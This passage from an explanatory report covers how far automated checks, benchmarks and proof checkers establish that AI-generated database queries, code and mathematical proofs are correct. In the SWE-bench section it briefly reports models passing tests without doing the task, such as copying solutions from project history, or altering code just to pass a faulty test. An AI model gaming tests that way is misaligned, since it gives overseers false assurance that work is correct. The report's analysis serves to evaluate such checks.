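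Limiting how many reviews each person does protects the quality of each review but doesn't add reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers had grown to 1.5 times its earlier level. If each had kept to the old number of reviews, they could have reviewed about 43% of pull requests instead of the actual 68%. The other 57% would have had to wait, be merged unread or never be written. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review. The company in their study moved most of the review work to automated reviewers, and its count of merged pull requests did not reflect the change.

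## What can a checker establish about a generated database query?

Programs can test much of a generated database query before anybody relies on the result, so a person has less to check than with a discharge letter, which a reviewer has to compare with the patient's record. Suppose the hospital manager now narrows the earlier question to "How many patients over 65 were readmitted within 30 days last year?"

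If the manager asks a model for the number itself, nobody can see how the model produced it. If the manager instead asks for a query in SQL, the language that most databases use, the model only translates the question and the database counts the records. The model can still translate badly, but it can no longer invent a figure. Other people can also read the short query, run it again next month, and test it on a few records for which they know the answer. The query inherits any mistakes in the records, and it can't answer a question on which the hospital has no data.

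### From parsing to a plausible number

The hospital's database has a table called `patients`, with one row per patient, and a table called `admissions`, with one row per stay. In 2026 the model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM admissions AS earlier
JOIN admissions AS later
  ON later.patient_id = earlier.patient_id
 AND later.admitted - earlier.discharged BETWEEN 1 AND 30
JOIN patients AS p
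  ON p.patient_id = later.patient_id
WHERE EXTRACT(YEAR FROM AGE(later.admitted, p.birth_date)) > 65
  AND later.admitted BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

The query matches each stay with any later stay by the same patient that began 1 to 30 days after the first ended. It keeps the matches in which the later stay began in 2025 and the patient was over 65, and counts them.

**Parsing.** A parser catches missing brackets and misspelt keywords. Each database product has its own variant of SQL's grammar. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that ended an Oracle query with `LIMIT 10`, which is correct in MySQL but returned an error in Oracle.

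A program can check that every table and column named in the query exists in the database. This catches a reference to a `readmissions` table that the hospital doesn't have, but it misses a query that uses the wrong existing column. For example, a query that needs the date of arrival might use `admitted`, which holds the date of the booking, when the date of arrival is in another column.

The database checks data types by testing whether each operation suits the kind of data it receives. This rules out subtracting a name from a date, or giving five pieces of text to Oracle's `CONCAT`, which joins exactly two. Some databases apply looser rules. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a query with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its human author meant that a test result was neither "-" nor "+-", but the database treated the standalone `'+-'` as false and ignored it. PostgreSQL,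 which has stricter rules, would have reported an error.

The hospital runs the query from a read-only account, so the database rejects any command to change or delete a record, however the model has worded it. Administrators can also limit the account to tables the manager is allowed to see.

Before running a query, the database can estimate how many rows it will have to process. If a query should pair only hospital stays by the same patient but the model leaves out that condition, 100,000 stays would produce 10 billion pairs. A limit on the estimated number of rows would stop the query. The estimate can be far off, so a time limit is a useful backup.

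Running a query rules out errors that depend on the data, such as a division by zero, but it is weak evidence that the query is right. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tested queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language. About 98.5% of the queries from Anthropic's Claude models ran. The best of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, got the right result for only 70.3% of the questions, even with notes that explained the terms, so about 28 of every 100 of its queries ran but were wrong.

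A program can check whether a result is plausible by comparing it with limits that somebody has set. For example, the number of readmitted patients can't exceed the number who stayed in the hospital, and it shouldn't be far from last year's figure. If 4,000 patients over 65 stayed in 2025, these limits rule out 9,000 and probably 0, but they don't show whether 480 or 620 is right.

### A query that passes every check and is wrong

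Suppose the database contains only these seven stays, all in 2025.

| Stay | Patient | Age | Admitted | Discharged | Diagnoses recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 71 | 3 March | 8 March | 2 |
| 2 | A | 71 | 20 March | 24 March | 2 |
| 3 | A | 71 | 10 April | 15 April | 1 |
| 4 | B | 80 | 5 May | 9 May | 1 |
| 5 | B | 80 | 28 May | 2 June | 3 |
| 6 | C | 50 | 2 August | 6 August | 1 |
| 7 | C | 50 | 12 August | 15 August | 2 |

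Patients A and B are over 65 and came back within 30 days, so the correct answer is 2. The query returns 3, because patient A came back twice and `COUNT(*)` counts both returns. Replacing it with `COUNT(DISTINCT p.patient_id)`, which counts each patient once, gives 2.

Joining another table can make the error larger. Suppose the model also joined a table with one row per diagnosis, to leave out returns for chemotherapy. None of these patients had chemotherapy, so the result should not change. But stay 2 now appears twice, stay 3 once and stay 5 three times, and the query returns 6.

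In the full database, the first query might return 620 when only 480 patients came back, and it would still pass every check. If stays averaged three diagnoses each, the second query would return about 1,860. That is nearly half of all the older patients, so a plausibility limit could catch the mistake. Automated checks are therefore better at finding large mistakes in a query than small ones.

The first query correctly counts returns, which somebody planning beds needs to know, so no checker could reject it on principle. The manager asked for the number of patients, but none of the seven checks compares the query with that request.

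Running the query may also fail to reveal the error. If patient A had come back only once, the wrong query and the right one would both return 2. Klopfenstein and colleagues found such a case in a widely used benchmark. The question was how many male patients with Behçet disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, had not stayed in hospital. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients, but both returned 2 on the test data. The researchers concluded that the question was ambiguous, because counting examinations would make sense as a measure of the hospital's workload.

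### Permitting only valid output

The checks above reject a query after the model has written it, while constrained decoding keeps the model from writing some invalid queries. After each token, software works out which tokens a given grammar allows next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the model has written `SELECT COUNT(` and gives a probability of 0.5 to `*`, 0.3 to `DISTINCT` and 0.2 to tokens that would break the grammar. After the software removes the invalid tokens, `*` has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and `DISTINCT` has 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The next token can no longer break the grammar, but the model is still more likely to count returns than patients.

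Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that this procedure cannot make a correct output less likely if the grammar permits that output. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct output without constraints. At each step t on the way to that output, let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens. With the constraint, the probability of the correct output becomes

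P / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. The proof assumes that the request and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same.

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON, a text format of labelled fields. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attributed most of such losses to differences in the instructions and the output format. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside JSON, with large differences between versions of the instructions. When it reasoned in ordinary text first and a second step put the answer into JSON, it scored 89.6% without constraints and 91.6% with them. These results support letting a model reason freely and constraining only the query, but they are weak evidence about long SQL queries because the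 tasks were puzzles and mathematics problems with simple answer formats.

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constraints had mixed effects on four kinds of business data. For invoices, they lowered average first-attempt accuracy from 90.0% to 87.6% but raised final accuracy from 90.0% to 95.2%. The first-attempt accuracy of one large model, Hermes-4-405B, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. The proof doesn't rule out such a drop, because the constraint may forbid correct outputs or the instructions may differ. An office should test its own model with and without the constraint.

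Constrained decoding software may also fail to enforce the whole specification. For JSON, the specification is usually a schema, which lists the fields a text must have and the values they can take. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), software has declared coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without an error, empirical coverage if the model's outputs comply with the schema in experiments, and true coverage only if it permits exactly the outputs the schema permits.

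A schema might require a year from 2000 to 2026. Software that reads the schema but ignores this range has declared coverage, yet the model can still write 2062. Software that permits only 2025 always produces valid output, but it prevents the model from writing 2024 even when 2024 is right. True coverage, where the software permits exactly what the schema permits, is hard to measure because a schema can permit infinitely many texts. Running a validator on the finished output will at least catch 2062.

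For SQL, the software can also limit the model to tables and columns that exist. This can hide errors that the database would otherwise report. Suppose that for 100 questions a model writes 70 correct queries, 20 wrong queries that run, and 10 queries with a column that the hospital doesn't have. Without the constraint, the database rejects those 10, and 20 of the other 90 answers are wrong, or 22%. With the constraint, the model has to use an existing column in each of the 10. If that gives the right answer in only 3 cases, 27 of the 100 answers are wrong, and the manager sees no error message. A made-up column can be a sign that the records don't contain what the manager needs, so the grammar should also let the model reply that the database can't answer the question.

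### How accurate generated queries are

Text-to-SQL is the translation of ordinary questions into SQL. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a widely used test with 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Each question has a human-written reference query, and many have a note explaining a term. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* describes a test built from business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns and require queries of over 100 lines.

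The usual score is execution accuracy. A program runs the generated query and the reference query on the same test database and counts the generated query as correct if the results match.

Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports Google's June 2026 figures for BIRD. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, give the best score on BIRD's leaderboard in August. They also write that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can score in the mid-80s but cost too much for offices with many queries. The score in the table's last row comes from *The Data Agent Benchmark*, a test that the software company PromptQL built with the University of California, Berkeley. Its 54 questions involve several databases, messy data and knowledge that employees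 have never written down.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5 | 72.8% |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
| BIRD | Best on the leaderboard, August 2026 | 82% |
| BIRD | Data engineers and database students | 93.0% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | o1-preview with XLANG Lab's own software | 23.6% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini, the leader in May 2026 | 90.3% |
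| Data Agent Benchmark | Best of five models | 38% |

A company that sells data software has a reason to publish a hard test, but the gap between 90% and 38% is still a reason not to assume that a model will match its leaderboard score in an office. BIRD's notes explain terms that a manager would take for granted. In *AptMQL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.4% without such notes, 13 percentage points lower than with them. A hospital can therefore probably get more accurate queries by writing down what counts as a readmission.

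Models don't always follow such definitions. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, examined 33 wrong queries from a model they were training and found that it had ignored the note in 8 of them. In one case, the note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the query included every recipe with a value below 5.

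### Wrong reference answers

Many of the reference queries are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts examine 498 BIRD questions, and 52.8% had a mistake in the question, the note or the reference query. So did 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with a public reference query. The Spider audit used the August 2025 versions of the queries, which XLANG Lab has since updated.

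Several of the mistakes would also affect the hospital. Some BIRD notes calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In January 2025, that formula would count a 65-year-old born in December 1959 as over 65. Four Spider queries leave out almost everything that happened on the last day of a period, because they treat the end date as midnight at the start of that day.

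Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 cases, correcting the reference query alone changed the grade of a CHESS answer from wrong to right. In 5 of those, the human author had forgotten `DISTINCT` in a count, which is also the mistake in the readmission query.

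Models can learn mistakes from faulty training data. Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 BIRD training questions, and 61% needed a correction or had no answer in the database. A model they trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it. They then trained a model on the corrected questions, with stricter scoring of its attempts, and it reached 93.0% and 94.2% on two corrected versions of a BIRD test set. They call this human-level accuracy, but the human score of 93.0% comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so nobody has compared the model with people on the same test.

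The human score is puzzling, because people could hardly match 93% of the reference queries if half of them were badly wrong. Perhaps many of the mistakes don't change the result, or the people who took the test shared the authors' habits.

Execution accuracy can mark a correct query as wrong even when the reference query is right. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for a list of customers could correctly return names, customer numbers or both, but most scoring programs accept only one of these.

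Checkers that compare a query's results with those of a reference query mark wrong queries as correct when the results match by chance. Zhu and Choi used a verification program to check the queries that had matched the reference result during training, and it found that 32.8% were not equivalent to the reference query. One averaged the prices of a customer's single items instead of whole orders, and the results matched because each order contained one item. When Klopfenstein and colleagues applied a similar program to ten systems on the BIRD benchmark, the systems' measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points. In many of the cases where the generated and reference queries disagreed, though, the reference query was wrong.

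### Comparing two queries on every possible database

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. One database on which their results differ proves they aren't equivalent, as the seven stays do for the two ways of counting readmissions. Matching results on even a thousand databases don't prove equivalence, because there are infinitely many others.

A program can sometimes prove that two queries are equivalent by reasoning about the queries themselves, but no program can settle every case. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether some finite set of data makes it true. SQL can express any such statement as a query that returns a row exactly when the statement is true. A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of queries could compare this query with one that never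 returns a row. The two are equivalent exactly when no finite set of data makes the statement true, so the program would be deciding what Trakhtenbrot proved no algorithm can.

Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore search only databases up to a fixed size. Their software turns the two queries into logical conditions and adds the condition that the results differ. A program called a solver then looks for data that meet all the conditions. For example, if one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, they return different results on a table containing only the number 2.

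If the solver finds no difference, the queries agree on all databases up to that size, but they may still differ on a larger one. The two readmission queries always agree if the hospital has had only two stays, because two stays contain at most one return. With three stays by the same patient, the results can differ.

An office can't use this method on a new question, because it has no correct query to compare with the generated one, but it can have the model write several queries and compare those. Shetty (2026), in *Keeping AI-Powered BI Honest*, suggests generating five and sending the question to a reviewer if fewer than 85% agree on how to join the tables. This finds questions that the model answers inconsistently, but it misses an error that all five queries share, such as counting returns instead of patients.

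### Who can judge what the query means

Somebody still has to decide whether the query fits the question, and often no one person has all the knowledge to do that. The manager knows whether the report is about patients or returns but can't read SQL, and the data analyst who can read it may not know what the report is for.

Even people who know SQL well make mistakes when checking queries. Zhu and Choi's experts worked through a checklist that included duplicates, ties, missing values and filters, and 16.2% of their first corrections failed a later check. A reviewing model did worse at finding mistakes. It found only 24.5% of them, although 90.6% of the mistakes it reported were real.

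Shetty describes a company pilot in which business users asked questions in plain English and a model wrote the SQL. Reviewers glanced at the query, thought it looked plausible and passed the answer on. About two weeks later, the finance department would find a discrepancy in a number that someone had already used to make a decision. Shetty concludes that asking a non-technical reviewer to approve SQL is worse than no review, because it gives everybody false assurance. This is one practitioner's account without measurements, but it fits the earlier evidence on automation bias. A manager who can't read `COUNT(*)` will almost never catch this error, and the approval may still persuade others to rely on the number.

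Shetty recommends showing the reviewer the original question, the quantities and filters in ordinary words, and the kind of result to expect. For the readmission query, a restatement could read:

> This number counts pairs of stays in which a patient over 65 came back in 2025, 1 to 30 days after leaving. A patient who came back twice counts at least twice, and a return that follows two recent stays counts twice. The count includes planned returns and excludes patients without a recorded date of birth.

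The manager can see at once that this isn't the number the report needs, and can also decide about planned returns. An analyst who read `COUNT(*)` as the number of returns could easily have missed the fourth sentence. Listing a few of the stays behind the number would also help, because patient A would appear twice.

A restatement is useful only if it describes the query. If the model is given the manager's question, it may repeat the question in its restatement, and the manager will then approve the restatement. The model should therefore receive the query and the description of the database, but not the question.

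Software can also compare the restatement with the question before anyone reads it. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested this method at Google, along with another that runs the query on small invented data sets. The methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system, which could then decline to answer. If 20 of every 100 queries are wrong and the check rejects no correct ones, an average of 87.2 answers are released and 7.2 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of about 8%, which is still too high for an annual report.

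The model could instead ask a question before it writes the query, for example whether a patient who came back twice should count once or twice. The manager can answer this without knowing any SQL, but the model has to detect that there are two readings before it can ask. People's questions to databases are often ambiguous, so *BIRD-INTERACT*, a successor to BIRD, tests models in such conversations.

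### Small languages for one kind of question

SQL can express almost anything about a database, including many plausible wrong answers. A domain-specific language is a formal language for one narrow subject. The hospital could design one for its activity reports, in which the readmission question looks like this:

```
count: patients
event: readmission
within_days: 30
age_over: 65
year: 2025
planned_returns: exclude
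```

The model fills in these six lines, and a program with fixed rules turns them into SQL. An analyst has already written the rule for counting patients, with `DISTINCT` in the right place, so the model can't leave it out. The model could still write `count: returns`, which is equally valid, but the manager can read that line and correct it. Fixed rules can also produce the restatement, so it can't describe the manager's question instead of the query.

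A checker can catch more errors in this language than in SQL. It can reject `within_days: 30` if the text names no event, or a year for which the hospital has no complete records. It can also explain the error in the hospital's own terms, which helps the model correct its output. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) describes this benefit in a small language for testing groups of connected computers. A person can read a test in that language as a description of an experiment, while the same test in ordinary program code is full of technical details that the reviewer has to check one by one.

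Thousands of employees at the Chinese internet company Baidu use a similar system every day. Lian, Li and colleagues describe it in *CoeusBI*. A model fills in an intermediate form, and a fixed program translates the form into SQL. The system also combines tables into views beforehand, so that most questions need only one view and the model doesn't have to join tables itself. It generates these views automatically, so a view that duplicates rows would pass the error on to every question that uses it.

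A small language can only express the questions its designers thought of. If the manager asks whether readmissions rise after holiday weekends, the six lines above can't express the question, and the office has to extend the language or return to SQL. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* also warns that designing and maintaining such a language takes considerable work, and that the benefits depend on keeping it small enough for a model to learn from a few examples. The work makes sense for reports the hospital produces every month. For a question that comes up once, an analyst could write the query in less time than designing the language would take.

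The hospital also has to get the shared definitions right. If the analyst who wrote the rule for patients forgot `DISTINCT`, every report would contain the same error. But the analyst can test the rule on the seven stays before anyone uses it, and correcting it once fixes all later reports.

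## How much does passing a test suite or a proof checker show?

An analyst who tries a hospital's counting rule on seven patient stays is testing the rule, and programmers check most code the same way. A proof checker can establish more, because it confirms a mathematical proof that a program meets a formal requirement on every possible input. Either check can accept a program that does the wrong thing, and tests sometimes reject correct programs too.

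### One function, tested and proved

Suppose the hospital asks a model for a function that decides whether a patient came back 1 to 30 days after leaving. The hospital numbers the days from 1 January 2025, so 8 March is day 67. The model writes the function in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs:

```lean
def isReadmission (left back : Nat) : Bool :=
  back - left ≤ 30
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up. A small test suite tries three cases.

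| Left on day | Came back on day | Days away | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 79 | 12 | yes |
| 129 | 148 | 19 | yes |
| 67 | 117 | 50 | no |

The function passes all three but is still wrong. `Nat` has no negative numbers, so 5 − 8 is 0 in Lean, and the function returns true whenever the second date is the same as or earlier than the first. A report that compares every pair of a patient's stays would also compare each stay with itself, and so would count every patient as readmitted.

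Passing the tests shows that the function gave the expected answers on these three inputs, on the computer that ran them. Any conclusion about other inputs or other computers is an inference. If the analyst drew enough cases at random from real records and all of them passed, she could estimate an upper limit on the error rate, as with the guideline questions. Programmers usually pick their tests by hand, which finds more errors if they think of awkward cases, such as a return on the same day, but doesn't let them estimate that limit.

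For a proof, somebody first has to write down what the function must do. Here is a corrected function with that requirement:

```lean
def isReadmission (left back : Nat) : Bool :=
  left < back && back - left ≤ 30

theorem isReadmission_correct (left back : Nat) :
    isReadmission left back = true ↔
      left + 1 ≤ back ∧ back ≤ left + 30 := by
  simp only [isReadmission, Bool.and_eq_true, decide_eq_true_eq]
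  omega
```

The theorem states that the function returns true exactly when (`↔`) the patient came back at least 1 day and (`∧`) at most 30 days after leaving. The last two lines are the proof, and `omega` is a routine that proves inequalities between whole numbers. The theorem is false for the first version of the function, for example when `left` is 8 and `back` is 5, so Lean would reject any proof the model wrote.

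If Lean accepts the proof, its kernel, a small program that checks each step, has confirmed that the theorem follows from Lean's rules. The function then gives the required answer for all the infinitely many pairs of days. This assumes that the kernel has no relevant bug and that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step, but issues a warning. When OpenAI published ten results on old open problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a "sorry" count of zero and concluded that every step was verified. A zero count is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient, because an author can also add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a reader should also check that list.

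### Correct programs that fail

Much of the evidence on how often tests give wrong results comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the original repair, as well as tests of whether the rest of the program still works. The model doesn't see any of these tests.

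In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleanup of the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and 500 problems were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

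In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One problem is to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of a program. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem's description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

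The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard cases. But that amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of 731 public tasks as suspicious. Models supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Without tasks that had this as their main flaw, its figures fall to about 23% and 25%, which are closer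 to the separate audit's.

These figures are the shares of problems that have bad tests, and the share of correct programs that fail may be much lower. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had software maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers found a valid change for only one problem. With so few cases, the true share of such problems could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. METR also used weaker models, whose failures were more often caused by real errors in their code.

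As models improve, a larger share of test failures comes from faulty tests. Suppose a test suite rejects every wrong program and 5% of the correct ones. If a model gets half of its programs right, about 5% of the rejected programs are correct. That share rises to nearly half if the model gets 95% right. An office that uses a strong model should therefore have somebody check both the test and the program when a program fails. If the program goes straight back to the model, the model may only change it to pass a bad test.

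### Programs that pass and aren't good enough

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 changes that five models had written and that had passed the tests, along with 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human changes.

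Competent reviewers disagree with a project's past decision about a third of the time, so METR scored the models relative to the 68% agreement rate. Even with this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without it, the maintainers accepted only a third to a half of them.

Half would be too high an estimate of how often passing code is wrong, because the maintainers also rejected working code for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A badly written script can still produce the correct figure for an annual report. But some of the rejected changes passed every test and still failed to fix the fault or broke something else.

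The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human author can respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The most recent model tested was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better. But the repairs were small, averaging 17 changed lines. In 2025 METR's own staff had reviewed work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 larger tasks, where the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, and the staff considered none of the passing work ready to merge.

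SWE-bench Pro's tests also accept some incorrect solutions. Engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of its tasks was tests that cover too little of the requested feature, while the models put this at 4.1%. This flaw is harder to notice than an overly strict test, which rejects good work. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by copying the solution from a project's history.

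### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain claimed full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had posed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean proofs for many of the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 results. OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

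The warning proved right within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because hardly anyone had read the rest yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the majority without a Lean proof.

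A proof checker catches errors that a tired referee can miss, such as a wrong sign deep in a long argument. To find out whether a result with a Lean proof is true, a mathematician can therefore read the formal statement and have a computer check the proof. The claimed result in one 199-page manuscript is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to exclude before. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a widely shared library of formal mathematics, so there is little room for a misleading definition.

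She still has to read the nine lines. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems they were supposed to settle. A proof checker can't confirm this, because the original problems exist only in ordinary mathematical prose and in people's understanding of it.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether anyone needed the result or who had the idea first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results from August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

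### Mistakes in the formal statement

A formal statement can fail to match what people meant. The theorem about readmissions, for example, has no condition excluding planned returns. If the hospital wants to leave those out, the function gives the wrong number even though it has been proved correct.

Other mistakes come from the notation. In Lean, dividing a number by 0 gives 0. A theorem that every ward's average stay is under ten days would therefore hold even for a ward with no patients, because its average comes out as 0. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. A theorem about patients who left after day 100 and before day 50 is true whatever it concludes, since there are no such patients.

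The most common danger with programs is probably a specification that is too weak. Suppose the hospital wants a program to remove duplicate entries from a list of patients, and the specification requires only that no patient appear twice in the result. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the result include everyone on the original list and nobody else. Tests easily catch this mistake, so it makes sense to run a few even on a proved program.

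On Lean's benchmark leaderboard for formal proofs, people review each proposed problem before it is added, and software verifies the solutions without human review.

### Models that write programs with proofs

Until recently, proving a program correct took far too much expert work for ordinary software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years.

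Models have begun to take over this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs that met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differed, but the author also has to write less of the proof in Dafny, because an automatic solver fills in most of the steps. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

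In that test, the models received the specification. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues also asked models to write the specification. On 189 small tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and an adequate specification 51.0% of the time, but its proofs succeeded only 3.6% of the time. In another 2025 benchmark, *CLEVER*, models had to write a specification equivalent to a hidden one written by a human, then write a program and proofs. They completed only 1 of 161 problems from start to finish.

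Those models are now old, and a system that can produce a formal proof for a 199-page paper would surely do better on the proofs. The checker rejects a failed proof, so the failure does little harm, but it will accept a program that meets a wrong specification, which is more dangerous. The specifications o4-mini wrote were inadequate about half the time, and getting more proofs right does not correct them.

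By early 2026 models could handle whole software libraries. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version includes a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This is a good specification because it is short and readable and captures most of what users want.

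Kiran Gopinathan then had a model test the library on millions of random inputs. He found no faults in the proved code, but he did find two elsewhere. One was a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved correct. The other was a memory error in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. A user who heard only that the library was verified might have assumed that the proof covered both parts.

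### When writing a specification is worthwhile

Checking output against a specification moves human work from the output to the specification. Somebody has to write the specification, or read one that a model has written, and judge whether it matches what the office wants. This saves work if the office can reuse the specification many times.

Let S be the cost of writing and checking a specification, and n the number of outputs it will apply to. Let r be the cost of a human review, η the share of errors a reviewer catches, and k the share of errors that violate the specification. As before, ρ is the probability that an output is correct and D the damage from using a wrong one. If we ignore false rejections and the cost of running the checker, the specification is the better choice when

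S/n + (1 − ρ)(1 − k)D < r + (1 − ρ)(1 − η)D.

With the earlier values, a review costs 20 and catches 60% of the errors, 3% of the outputs are wrong, and an error does damage of 1,000. Review then costs 20 + 12 = 32 per output, including the damage from the errors it misses. A specification that costs 2,000 becomes cheaper than review after 77 outputs if 80% of the errors violate it, and after 182 if only 30% do.

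If an error causes 10,000 in damage, a specification that covers 30% of the errors can never replace the reviewer at any volume of output, because the reviewer catches twice as many, though an office could still use both.

A specification can be worthwhile even for a single output if it is much shorter than the output. The zeta result is an extreme case, with nine lines of specification for 199 pages of output, and such a short specification was possible only because other people had already written the definitions in Mathlib. For seL4, the most abstract specification alone was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. A formal statement of what one database query should count would be about as long as the query and probably harder for the manager to read, so a reviewer might as well read the query itself or a restatement of it in ordinary words.

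Producing the proof is becoming a smaller part of the work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Producing proofs faster does little to reduce the time needed from people who know what the output is for.

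A pharmacist could write a formal specification for part of a discharge letter, though nobody can write one for everything that makes a letter good. She could require that every drug and dose in the letter match the hospital's prescribing record, and that every current prescription appear. A program could then check thousands of letters against these rules, including for omissions, which human reviewers tend to miss. A physician would still have to check whether the letter explains why a dose changed.

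## Can another model do the checking and release output by itself?

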